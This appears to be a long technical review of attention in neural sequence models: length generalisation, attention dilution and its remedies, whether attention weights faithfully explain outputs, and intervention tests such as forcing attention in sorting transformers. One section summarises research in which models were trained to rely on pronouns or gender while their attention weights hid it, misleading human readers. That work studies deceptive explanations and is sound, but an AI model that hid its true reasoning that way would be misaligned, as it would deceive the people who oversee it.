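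Han and colleagues tested their classification on small transformers trained on up to 20 positions and evaluated on 30 to 80. With one layer and one head, 6 of 35 combinations of encoding and task generalized to longer inputs, and $\alpha_L$ separated them perfectly from the other 29. The researchers acknowledge that $\alpha_L$ predicts no better than the broad classification it explains. The theory does not cover tasks where the symbols' content determines where to attend, including sorting and addition. A model with enough layers can also overcome the limits on a single head.

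A perfect $\alpha_L$ doesn't guarantee sharp attention, because it records only which position scores highest. A relative head can score the previous position highest at every length, but if its scores stay within a fixed range, the weight on that position will still be diluted as the input grows. Averaging over rows can also hide where a head starts to fail. One head with a rotary encoding, a common relative scheme, was trained to find the first position. Its $\alpha_L$ was 0.80 at length 30, 0.40 at length 40 and 0.20 at length 60. These lengths have 10, 20 and 40 new rows, so the head was correct on eight rows each time, and $\alpha_L$ fell only because there were more rows to average over.

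### Separating content from location

The recurrent models in the lookup-table studies have no explicit position numbers, so attention has to find the next table from the encoder's vectors. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* tests whether an explicit location mechanism generalizes better to longer inputs. At each step, the model chooses a centre and a width, and a bell curve around the centre gives each position its weight. The centre can depend on the average position attended to at the previous step, a whole number of positions to move, and a point at a fixed fraction of the input. The model can therefore move one position to the right of where it last attended. This rule is the same at any length, so the model doesn't need a counter that runs past its training range.

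The bell curve also removes dilution. At its narrowest setting, the next position gets about a thousandth of the peak's weight, no matter how many positions there are. As with seq2attn, the sharpness comes from the architecture, so only the location of the peak can be evidence of learning.

On the ordinary lookup task, with training chains of up to four tables, the best standard attention fell from 100% accuracy to 0% when the chains grew by three tables. The location model did much better. Every symbol it wrote was correct, but it often wrote the end marker too soon. The study suggests that the decoder had learned to end its output after a certain number of steps. Someone looking only at whole-sequence accuracy could have wrongly blamed attention for these errors.

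Tasks that require finding a marker need content as well, so a second model mixes the two kinds of attention:

$$\alpha_{ij} = g_i\,\lambda_{ij} + (1-g_i)\,\gamma_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the location attention, $\gamma$ is ordinary content attention, and $g_i$ is a learned share between 0 and 1. In one printed example with irrelevant tables before an exclamation mark, the model used location to read the starting string, switched to content to find the first table after the mark, then returned to location and moved one place at a time. Readers can see from $g_i$ which rule produced a row, which they can't see from an ordinary trace.

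Averaged over the three versions of the task, attention error rose about threefold from familiar lengths to chains with five extra tables for the mixed model, and elevenfold with Bahdanau and colleagues' way of scoring positions. This error is the squared distance from the target pattern, so it doesn't distinguish diluted attention from attention to the wrong place. Better accuracy before the end marker suggests that the mixed model found the right table more often on the version with irrelevant tables, but it improved only a little on the reversed version. When early endings count as errors, the mixed model's accuracy on those two versions never exceeded 40% with one extra table or 5% with two.

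### Remedies for dilution

The most direct remedy for diluted attention is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with $\log n$. If a model has a margin of 5 on 16 positions, multiplying its scores by $\log n/\log 16$ raises the margin to 12.5 on 1,024 positions, and the target's weight from 0.13 to 0.996. If a wrong position leads the target by 1, the same factor raises that lead to 2.5, which reduces the target's weight from 37% of the wrong position's weight to 8%.

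Another option is to replace softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses $\tau$ so that the weights sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \max(0,\; e_{ij} - \tau_i)$$

If the target's score is at least 1 higher than every other score, it gets all the weight at any length. If it leads equally scored competitors by a smaller margin $m$, its weight is $m + (1-m)/n$, which approaches $m$ as $n$ grows instead of falling to zero. The required margin therefore no longer grows with $\log n$. But a target that trails the highest score by 1 or more gets no weight, whereas softmax would still give it some.

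*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested a family of such functions in Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant without position encodings. On a recall task with training inputs of length 64, a function between softmax and sparsemax averaged 89% at 16 times that length and 61% at 32 times. Softmax restricted to the 32 highest-scoring positions averaged 68% and 27% at those lengths. Under this restriction, a position shares attention with at most 31 others, so dilution over the whole input can't explain the restricted softmax's decline.

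Sparse functions helped much less on other tasks. The same intermediate function averaged 98% accuracy when sorting sequences twice the trained length, but 7% at four times the trained length. On reversal, its accuracy fell to 26% at only 1.5 times the trained length, with large differences among the three seeds. Santos and colleagues compare accuracies but not target positions, so these failures could have several causes. The drop on reversal would fit Han and colleagues' result that a purely positional head fails when the distance to its target changes, although these models would have to infer position in some other way.

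A third remedy leaves the attention weights diluted and corrects the output. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the model must give equal probability to every symbol absent from the input. Uniform attention is the right solution here, because each symbol present should lower its own probability, but with $s$ symbols each contributes only $1/s$ of its vector. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, if a one-layer model separates present from absent symbols by a score gap of at least $C$ at lengths 1 and 2, it still separates them at length $s$ by a gap of at least $2C/s$, so it keeps following the rule but its answers become less decisive.

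Normalising after attention can restore the lost scale. In experiments with nine possible symbols, models with this step generalised to longer inputs after training on length 3 or more. Zsámboki and colleagues found similar benefits on a retrieval task and a bracket language, but little difference between the types of normalisation on one of two other formal languages. Normalisation rescales the whole sum, so it can't recover a target that irrelevant vectors have already swamped. It also makes traces easier to misread, because two models can show equally diluted attention on long inputs while only the one without normalisation fails.

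### Errors that sharper attention leaves in place

In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) separates dispersion from two other problems by taking the softmax temperature to zero, so that only the highest-scoring candidates count. One demonstration uses the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The model is given one card and has to judge whether any pair on the table completes a set with it, so its candidates are pairs. Eight cards on the table make 28 pairs, and 364 cards make 66,066.

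Six layers trained with eight cards averaged 72.0% when given 364 cards. Multiplying their scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised the average to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, and setting the temperature to zero raised it to 99.8%. Since the learned weights stayed the same, the scores must already have ranked the candidates correctly in nearly all cases. This is much stronger evidence of dispersion than a blurred heatmap, which would look similar if the ranking had failed.

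Sharper attention can't help when the scores no longer distinguish the target from the next-best item. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution and finds it in maximum retrieval, the task that Veličković and colleagues designed to show dispersion. Each item in a set has a random priority and a class, and the model must name the class of the item with the highest priority. If priorities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap between the top two is $1/(n+1)$, or 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096. The scores learned by the softmax networks had errors equivalent to a few thousandths of the priority range. Errors of that size rarely matter among 16 items but can easily reverse the order of the top two among thousands.

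A different network, which compared priorities directly within the layer, avoided that problem and suffered only from dispersion. When it used a soft count of those comparisons, its accuracy fell to 42% on 4,096 items. At zero temperature, the same weights were at least 99.96% accurate at every size and on every seed. Changing the temperature can therefore repair this network but not the other, which fails on the same task for a different reason.

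The remaining problem, carried error, affects networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and pass vectors from one round to the next, because small inaccuracies accumulate. Mohsenvand found that, in a search through a graph, the correct node's lead over a wrong one shrank with depth until the network chose the wrong node. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this because the vectors that produce the scores have already drifted. A trace of the final round would show attention to the wrong place, although the fault began several rounds earlier.

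### Measuring rank, margin and weight as inputs grow

To tell these cases apart, a practitioner can record three quantities for the target at each step and plot them against input length. The rank is 1 if the target has the highest score, 2 if one position scores higher, and so on. The margin is the target's lead over its best competitor, negative if the target trails:

$$m_i = e_{i,t_i} - \max_{j \ne t_i} e_{ij}$$

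The weight is $\alpha_{i,t_i}$, as before. For softmax, the margin is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target's weight to the best competitor's, so saved weights are enough to compute it unless they have been rounded to zero. For sparse functions, you need the raw scores.

A further quantity explains why the weight changes. Let $K_i$ be the effective number of competitors, counting each one in proportion to how close it comes to the best of them:

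$$K_i = \sum_{j \ne t_i} \exp\!\left(e_{ij} - \max_{k \ne t_i} e_{ik}\right)$$

It is close to 1 if there is a single serious rival and equals $n-1$ if all competitors tie. The softmax formula then becomes:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{i,t_i}}{1-\alpha_{i,t_i}} = m_i - \ln K_i$$

A fall in the target's weight must therefore come from a smaller margin, a larger number of effective competitors, or both. In the example with a margin of 5, lengthening the input from 16 to 1,024 positions raises $\ln K_i$ from 2.7 to 6.9 and leaves the margin unchanged.

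| Target's rank | Margin on longer inputs | Target's weight | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | Falls | Dilution by additional competitors |
| 1 | Shrinks towards 0 | Falls | Scores are losing the distinction, and the rank may change at a greater length |
| 2 or lower | Slightly negative | Close to the leader's | Failure to separate near-equal candidates |
| 2 or lower | Strongly negative | Near 0 | Attention to the wrong place |
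| 1 | Steady or growing | Stays high | Any error probably arises outside this head |

If a sink such as the start token has the highest score, every target ranks second at best, so the rank and margin should exclude the sink, and its weight should be reported alongside them. If several positions hold the right answer, such as all the writes of the correct bit, they count as one target and their weights are added. Giving the model the correct previous outputs prevents one early mistake from moving every later target.

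If a head's attention seems diluted, a quick check is to multiply its scores by 2 or 4 at test time. Accuracy should recover if dilution caused the errors. If accuracy doesn't recover, the diluted weights may have been harmless, or another part of the model may also fail on long inputs. Scaling every head at once is less informative because some heads may need to average over many positions.

When the target no longer gets the most attention, it is more useful to know which position does than how large the margin is. If that position is always the same distance from the query, this suggests a relative rule that can't follow the target. If it is always near the beginning or end of the input, this suggests a position term that has grown too large. If its content resembles the target's, this suggests that the model has trouble distinguishing similar content.

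Lengthening an input can change several things at once, but test sets can separate them. One set can add blanks without adding plausible competitors, another can add competitors at a fixed length, and a third can move the target further away while keeping the length and the number of competitors constant. Rare errors like those in the flip-flop task barely affect the average rank and margin, so the wrong answers need a separate plot.

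## Why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence

Inferring a model's solution from its attention trace relies on a second claim, that the model's output depends on what the head retrieves. Rank, margin and weight do not establish this, because they only describe where the head attends.

### Where weight and influence come apart

The vector at a position may hold little information about the symbol there. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how evenly the words of a text influence each of the encoder's vectors. On their scale, 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. The averages for three text-classification datasets ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 for LSTM encoders and from 0.46 to 0.76 for transformers. A large attention weight on one of these vectors therefore falls on a blend of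 many words.

The length of the vector matters too. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a vector of length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a vector of length 2.0. The first adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the head's output, and the second adds one of length 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. The second contribution is five times as large, although its weight is only a quarter of the first's.

Information can also bypass the attention weights, through the decoder's starting state in a recurrent model or the residual connection in a transformer. If the residual connection carries a vector of length 10, the head in this example changes it by less than 5%, because its two contributions add up to a vector of length at most 0.48.

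Finally, later layers may discard what the head fetched. Let $f(x_j)$ be the vector that the head would add to the layer's output if position $j$ had all the weight, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to the head's output at step $i$. For small changes, the contribution from position $j$ affects the output by roughly

$$\alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

If $f(x_j)$ is perpendicular to $g_i$, the product is zero however large the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is. An attention trace records only the weight, not the product. Even the product describes the vector at position $j$ rather than the input symbol there, and that vector may be a blend of several inputs.

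### Weighting by vector size

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. When they tried this on BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads trained to fill in missing words, the length of $f(x_j)$ typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

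The correction mattered most for separator tokens, a common kind of attention sink. Their weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. In BERT, common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but not lower weights.

A second experiment used a German-to-English translation model and sentences in which human annotators had marked the corresponding words. For each English word, the researchers picked the German word with the largest weight, or with the longest weighted vector, and counted disagreements with the annotators. In the best layer, at the step where the decoder reads the English word, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for weighted vectors. At the step where it predicts the word, the rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. Using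 the reading step instead of the predicting step lowered the error rate more than using weighted vectors instead of weights did.

A practitioner can compute target mass from these lengths by dividing each by its row's total. This accounts for vector size, but not for mixing, other routes or what later layers do. Lengths also don't capture direction, so two long vectors that point opposite ways both look important even if they cancel.

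### Changing the weights of a trained classifier

Jain and Wallace (2019) started a dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*, which tested whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights lead to different predictions. They expected both to hold if attention explained a model's predictions. Most of their models had a bidirectional LSTM encoder followed by one attention layer. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

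Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by how strongly the prediction responded to small changes in each word, then compared the two rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, both correlations rose to about 0.65. They suspected that agreement had been low because the LSTM mixes information across words.

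They then kept the encoder's vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed this probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For the same review, they found weights that were high on "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably decide the answer and different weights did change the output.

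The design of the classifier makes this less surprising. Its output depends on the attention weights only through

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j s_j\Big), \qquad s_j = \theta \cdot h_j$$

where $\theta$ is the output layer's weight vector and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. Each position supplies a single number $s_j$, and the prediction depends on their weighted average. If the encoder has spread the verdict so that every $s_j$ is −4.6, the probability is 0.01 whatever the weights. Even when the numbers differ, an average film review has 179 words, and only two conditions restrict the alternatives: the weights must sum to 1 and the average must stay the same. That leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction, as long as none becomes negative.

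### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model computes its weights with parts that it trained together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parts and chosen new ones separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one. They proposed four tests for LSTM classifiers:

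- Fix the weights to be uniform and retrain, to see whether the task needs attention at all.
- Train eight models with different random seeds, to see how much attention varies anyway.
- Freeze the LSTM's attention weights and use them in a simpler model that processes each word separately, to see whether they carry useful information about the words.
- Train an adversary, a single model that must match the original's predictions on all texts while attending as differently as possible.

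The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are at most 1. The same adversaries appear in the third and last rows.

| Model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (IMDb) | Film sentences (SST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| LSTM adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
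| Word-by-word model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Word-by-word model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Word-by-word model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On two news datasets, uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these datasets because you can't test whether attention explains anything using a model that doesn't need it. Attention weights were fairly stable across seeds for the film sentences, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.

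The result is clearest for the film reviews. The adversary matched the original model's accuracy with very different attention, but the word-by-word model did much worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform ones. The original weights, unlike the adversary's, had therefore picked out informative words. The diabetes comparison is weaker because that adversary was itself less accurate than the original model. A milder adversary kept the original score of 0.775, but its attention differed less from the original.

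The shuffling result still holds after these tests. A newly trained adversary has a different encoder, which may have moved the information to wherever its attention falls. Its success shows that the task can be solved with different attention weights, but not what the original model relies on. Shuffling the attention weights inside one trained model tests that directly, and for many texts it barely changed the output. The original weights can therefore contain information about which words matter even though the classifier's output barely depends on those weights.

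### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance and ignoring how those vectors relate to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether a classifier with five or ten classes changed its decision.

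In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of documents. Removing it usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, so the weights were somewhat informative. Many documents probably repeat the evidence. For example, several sentences of a question about sport may each reveal the topic.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. These included ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, which corresponds to $g_i \cdot f(x_j)$ in the product above, and ranking by that gradient times the weight. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient alone took fewer removals than ranking by attention for at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Ranking by gradient times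 weight often took slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

Attention weights indicated influence better when the encoder mixed less information between words. In word-level models with recurrent encoders, the decision often didn't change until most of the attention weights were removed. It changed after fewer removals with encoders that combined only neighbouring words, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the vectors by influence about as well as gradients did, or better.

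### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can rely on words to which it appears to pay no attention. They chose words that a task requires and added a training penalty for attending to them:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_j\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of forbidden positions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when those positions have no attention weight and grows without limit as their combined share of the weight approaches 1.

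One task was to identify the gender of a biography's subject, with labels based entirely on the pronouns. An ordinary LSTM model put 96.8% of its attention weight on the pronouns and was always right. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, their share fell to practically zero, but the model was still always right. A model trained without the pronouns was right only 63.3% of the time, so the penalised model must have been using them.

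The LSTM could do this because its recurrent connections carry a pronoun's information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model that attended directly to separate word vectors couldn't move information this way, yet it scored 99.2% with only 0.8% of its weight on the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues found that when models can't move the information, they tend to compensate for low weights by lengthening the vectors. To contribute as much as the other words combined, pronoun vectors with 0.8% of the weight would have to be about 124 times as long as the others. This difference in length would show up in Kobayashi and colleagues' measure but not in an attention trace.

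Hiding the dependence sometimes reduced accuracy. In a sentiment task, each film review was paired with an unrelated sentence, and the penalty applied to the whole review. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, where guessing gives about 50%.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "explanation". An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people, or faithful, meaning that it matches what caused the output. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrated the difference with models that predicted whether a biography described a surgeon or another physician. People who saw manipulated attention weights believed the models ignored gender, although the models relied on it heavily.

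In a sequence task, a bright diagonal in the attention map looks like a plausible explanation because it matches how a person would do the task. Even a target pattern written down in advance comes from an algorithm that a person thought of, so matching it doesn't make the attention map a faithful account of how the model produced its output.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the later shift towards causal tests. They describe two requirements for a faithful explanation. Removing the parts it identifies as important should damage performance, and removing the others should not. They warn that both tests can mislead when parts do the same job. If two heads each fetch t2, removing either one alone may change nothing, so both look unimportant until the researcher removes them together.

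Measurements made without intervening on the model can still be informative. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information the vectors at each attention rank carry about the model's output. With an LSTM encoder and a scoring network like that of Bahdanau and colleagues, higher-ranked vectors were consistently more informative. The ranking became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal, which is another reason to distrust largest-weight accuracy when the largest weight is only slightly above the next. But a vector can carry a lot of information about the output without the model using it, for example if another position holds the same information.

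### Tasks that need a different input at each step

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested sequence-to-sequence tasks. Serrano and Smith tested only text classification and doubted that changed decisions would be a useful measure in tasks where almost any disturbance changes the output. These results therefore don't establish how often attention is misleading in a task such as lookup tables.

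There are reasons to expect the weights to matter more there. A classifier gives one answer, and many words may support it. A lookup-table model gives several, and each usually needs a different input. Consider a decoder that receives only single-symbol vectors with no information about order, as in Korrel and colleagues' seq2attn. With uniform weights, "001 t2 t1" and "001 t1 t2" would both give it

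$$c = \tfrac{1}{3}(h_{001} + h_{t1} + h_{t2})$$

at every step. Since the inputs to the decoder are identical, it would have to give the same output for both problems, although they often have different answers. To solve both, the model must use its weights to distinguish the order. With a recurrent encoder the argument fails, because the vector for each table can also record what came before it.

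Some evidence suggests that attention weights do influence outputs in some cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling attention weights had a much larger effect on question answering over news articles, the most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes work in which attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare pairs of sequences. When Korrel gave guided lookup-table models the correct weights at test time, they handled longer chains much better, so their outputs did depend on the weights.

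However, a model can attend to the wrong positions even when the task needs a different input at each step. Pruthi and colleagues also trained encoder-decoders to copy sequences, reverse them, swap neighbouring symbols and translate from English to German, with a penalty for attending to the correct position at each step. They report that attention was easy to manipulate in sequence tasks as well as in classification. Their encoder was recurrent and read in both directions, so neighbouring positions could hold the information that the decoder needed. The results show that an encoder-decoder can produce the right symbols without the expected diagonal in its attention weights. Ordinary training doesn't penalise attention to the correct position, so the results don't show how often models learn to do this by themselves.

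### When a near-zero weight rules out a dependence

A tiny attention weight might rule out influence, even if a large one doesn't establish it. In a footnote to their flip-flop study, Liu and colleagues accept that attention patterns can mislead, but argue that the weights set an upper bound on how strongly one token depends on another, and that a near-zero weight therefore means there is no dependence.

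For one head, the argument is simple. If no vector that the head can fetch is longer than $B$, then

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert \le \alpha_{ij} B$$

With a weight of 0.001 and a maximum length $B$ of 2, position $j$ adds at most 0.002 to the head's output. In a model with one layer and one head, information from position $j$ can reach the output at another position only through that head, so the bound covers all of it. The bound is loose when $B$ is large, as the models with lengthened pronoun vectors show, but if the weight is exactly zero, the bound is zero for any $B$.

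The bound also covers only what the head fetches with its current attention weights, so a near-zero weight on a position doesn't tell us what would happen if the symbol there were replaced. In the simpler flip-flop task, a head that attends to the latest write gives no weight to a blank that follows it. If the blank became a write, the head would attend to it and the answer could change. The output therefore depends on that position holding a blank, even though the head takes nothing from it.

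In a model with several layers, a position may already hold information copied from other positions. Suppose that in layer 1 the position of t1 attends to t2 and copies its content. In layer 2, the row that produces the answer gives t1 a weight of 1 and t2 a weight of 0. t2 looks irrelevant in the layer 2 trace, but the answer can depend on it entirely. A recurrent encoder also mixes information between positions before attention is applied, which is how the penalised LSTM could use pronouns with practically no weight on them.

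To rule out that a transformer transfers content from a symbol to the output, the researcher has to check every route between them, through all heads, layers and residual connections. Each route must contain a link whose weight is zero or negligible given the lengths of the vectors. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero and many small contributions can add up, the bound is most useful in small models and in models with sparse attention.

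### Whether sparse attention is easier to interpret

Sparse attention gives most positions a weight of zero, but the few that remain need not correspond to a few influential words, because the vector at each position can blend many words. When Meister and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, which produces sparse weights, in text classifiers, the encoders' vectors still blended many words. In LSTM models of film reviews, the mixing score was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Attention also agreed better with the importance of these vectors than with the importance of the words.

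On the same reviews, agreement between attention and word importance fell as the researchers made attention sparser. They suggest that a model restricted to a few vectors may respond by spreading information differently among them. They also cite Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made attention more useful as an explanation by another measure, so the result may depend on what counts as a good explanation.

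The results of a small experiment on addition are more favourable. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two transformers that add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer. Both give correct sums in the printed examples. The ordinary model spreads its attention widely. The model trained with a sparsity penalty first attends to the two digits it has to add, and in the next layer attends to the carry only when there is one.

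The difference from Meister and colleagues' LSTM results may come from where the sparsity applies. Their LSTM encoder mixed information across words before sparse attention selected among its vectors. In the addition model, information can move between positions only through attention, so making attention sparse also limits the mixing. Zero weights in successive layers can then block entire paths between positions, which strengthens the upper-bound argument. The printed patterns still don't establish that the model uses the carry it attends to.

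*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the same approach for already trained language models. Researchers fine-tune the model with a penalty on the number of active attention links, while requiring it to predict text about as well as before. The survey lists the extra fine-tuning as the method's drawback. Fine-tuning also changes the model under study, and the sparse version may use a different mechanism from the original even if it performs equally well.

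## Testing a reading by changing the attention

A researcher can test whether a model's output depends on what a head retrieves by changing the attention and checking whether the output changes as the reading predicts. The prediction has to be specific because many kinds of damage lower a network's accuracy. Suppose the reading is that a lookup-table model applies whichever table it attends to. If the researcher moves the attention at the second step of "001 t2 t1" from t2 to t1, the model should write the string that t1 assigns to 001. Any other wrong answer would suggest that the attention matters, but not that it selects the table.

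### Four interventions in order of cost

| Intervention | Question | Result that supports the reading | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a head or layer | Does the model need it? | Accuracy falls at the steps where the reading says the model uses it | Accuracy holds, even without other heads that might do the same job |
| Replace its output with an average | Does the model need what the head retrieves from this particular input? | Accuracy falls at the same steps | Accuracy holds, so a constant is enough |
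| Force attention onto a chosen position | Does the attended position determine the output? | The model gives the answer that the algorithm would give from that position | The answer stays the same or changes to something unrelated |
| Copy attention from another input | Do the weights account for the difference between the two inputs? | The model gives the answer that the algorithm would give from the copied positions | The answer stays the same or changes to something unrelated |

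To remove a head, the researcher sets its output to zero and runs the model again. Testing every head separately takes one evaluation per head, or 144 for BERT. Zero can be an unusual value for that output, though. If a head adds nearly the same vector for every input, later layers may depend on that vector, so removing the head can lower accuracy even if it doesn't select any particular tokens.

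Replacing the output with its average over many inputs keeps the part that is constant across inputs and discards what is specific to the current one. The researcher first has to collect the averages. Kadem and Zheng note that this method is less likely than removing the output to produce activity that never occurs in normal use.

Forcing attention means giving one position a weight of 1 and all others 0. It takes more preparation, since the researcher has to choose a position and work out the expected answer at each step. Korrel used this kind of intervention to correct guided lookup-table models at test time.

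Copying attention from one input to another also requires that the two inputs have different target patterns. Suppose a model sorts 7 3 5 by reading positions 1, 2 and 0, and sorts 3 7 5 by reading positions 0, 2 and 1. If the researcher copies the second set of weights into the first problem and supplies the correct previous outputs, a model that outputs the values it attends to should produce 7 5 3. If it still produces 3 5 7, those weights don't determine its answer. Two lookup-table problems of the same length would be a poor choice because they share a diagonal target pattern.

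Copying attention weights is a narrow form of activation patching, in which researchers replace part of a network's internal activity, often with activity from another input. Copying the weights changes only how much a head draws from each position, while patching the head's whole output also changes the information it takes from those positions.

### Removing a layer from sorting models

Gatmiry and colleagues used removal to discover that apparently identical sorting models had learned different solutions. They trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer and no position encodings, to sort 16 distinct numbers, a task that needs only one layer. The training data came in the same order each time, and only the starting weights differed.

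All the models in the comparison sorted lists of the training length perfectly. Without the second attention layer, some still sorted every list correctly, while the others sorted almost none. No model could sort without the first attention layer. The researchers call models that don't need the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage. Only the two-stage models also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly.

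The researchers could also choose which solution training produced. When both layers started with weights of the same scale, 26 of 100 models were two-stage. Increasing the second layer's starting scale by 30% made all of them two-stage, and increasing the first layer's by 20% instead made all of them single-stage. Models steered this way mostly generalised like others of their type, though some generalised less well when the second layer's scale was too large.

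The first layer also attended to fewer positions in the two-stage models than in the single-stage models, counting only positions with a weight above 0.04. At the training length, both layers of the two-stage models attended to about 1.5 positions each, compared with about 3.6 for the first layer of the single-stage models. On lists eight times as long, the first layer attended to 3.1 positions in the two-stage models and 8.7 in the single-stage models.

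Someone who judged the models by their traces would correctly prefer the two-stage ones. But the single-stage models, whose attention was more diffuse, made no errors on ordinary lists of the training length. They could still write the right number when their attention favoured the wrong one. The researchers suggest that attention gathers a few candidates and the feed-forward layers choose among them. Attention also spread out in models that continued to work, partly because of dilution. At 16 times the training length, the second layer of two-stage models attended to about 6 positions.

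### Why long lists contain small gaps

The researchers explain the difference in generalisation by the gap between each number and the next larger one in the list. If a list contains $K$ distinct numbers drawn at random from 1 to $N$, the average gap is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

and the probability that a given gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$. With numbers from 1 to 256:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
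|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A list of 16 numbers rarely has many small gaps, so a model can do almost perfectly in training without handling lists that do. Long lists inevitably have many small gaps because more numbers share the same range.

Short lists of a kind that was rare in training can expose this weakness too. Single-stage models couldn't sort shuffled runs of consecutive integers even at the training length, while two-stage models could.

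Training on longer lists made single-stage models better at small gaps, and those trained on lists of 64 numbers handled fully consecutive lists perfectly. But longer lists also made large gaps rare in training, and the largest gap that either type of model could handle shrank.

### Forcing the model to read another number

Removing the second layer from two-stage models had very different effects depending on the gap to the next number. When the next number was exactly one higher, most of these models still chose it every time, although they could no longer sort whole lists. Accuracy averaged over all steps would not have shown this difference.

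Gatmiry and colleagues forced attention onto chosen numbers to find out what each layer contributed. The first layer can influence the answer directly or by changing what the second layer does. In one test, they made the first layer attend to a chosen number but kept its input to the second layer unchanged, so the change could affect the answer only directly. In the other, they made the second layer attend to the chosen number. An intervention succeeded if the model then wrote that number.

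They ran both tests on 23 two-stage models with lists of 32 numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 512. At a gap of 1, either intervention could change the answer, though success rates varied widely between models. On about 20% of inputs, each intervention succeeded on its own. At a gap of 10, the direct route from the first layer had much less influence, and by 20 the success rate for intervening on it was near zero. Intervening on the second layer succeeded close to 100% of the time at these larger gaps.

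These results support the reading more strongly than removal does. Damaging the second layer could have produced any wrong number, but forcing its attention made the model write the chosen number. If the model had kept its original answer or written an unrelated number, the trace would have been a poor guide to how the model produced its answer.

In a further test of how the layers work together, the researchers set the current number to 250, forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers, and recorded which number the second layer attended to most. This number usually lay between 250 and the forced number. It rose with the forced number but levelled off at about 300. They infer that the first layer supplies a rough upper limit, which narrows the second layer's search. It may level off because limits that far above the current number are very rare in training.

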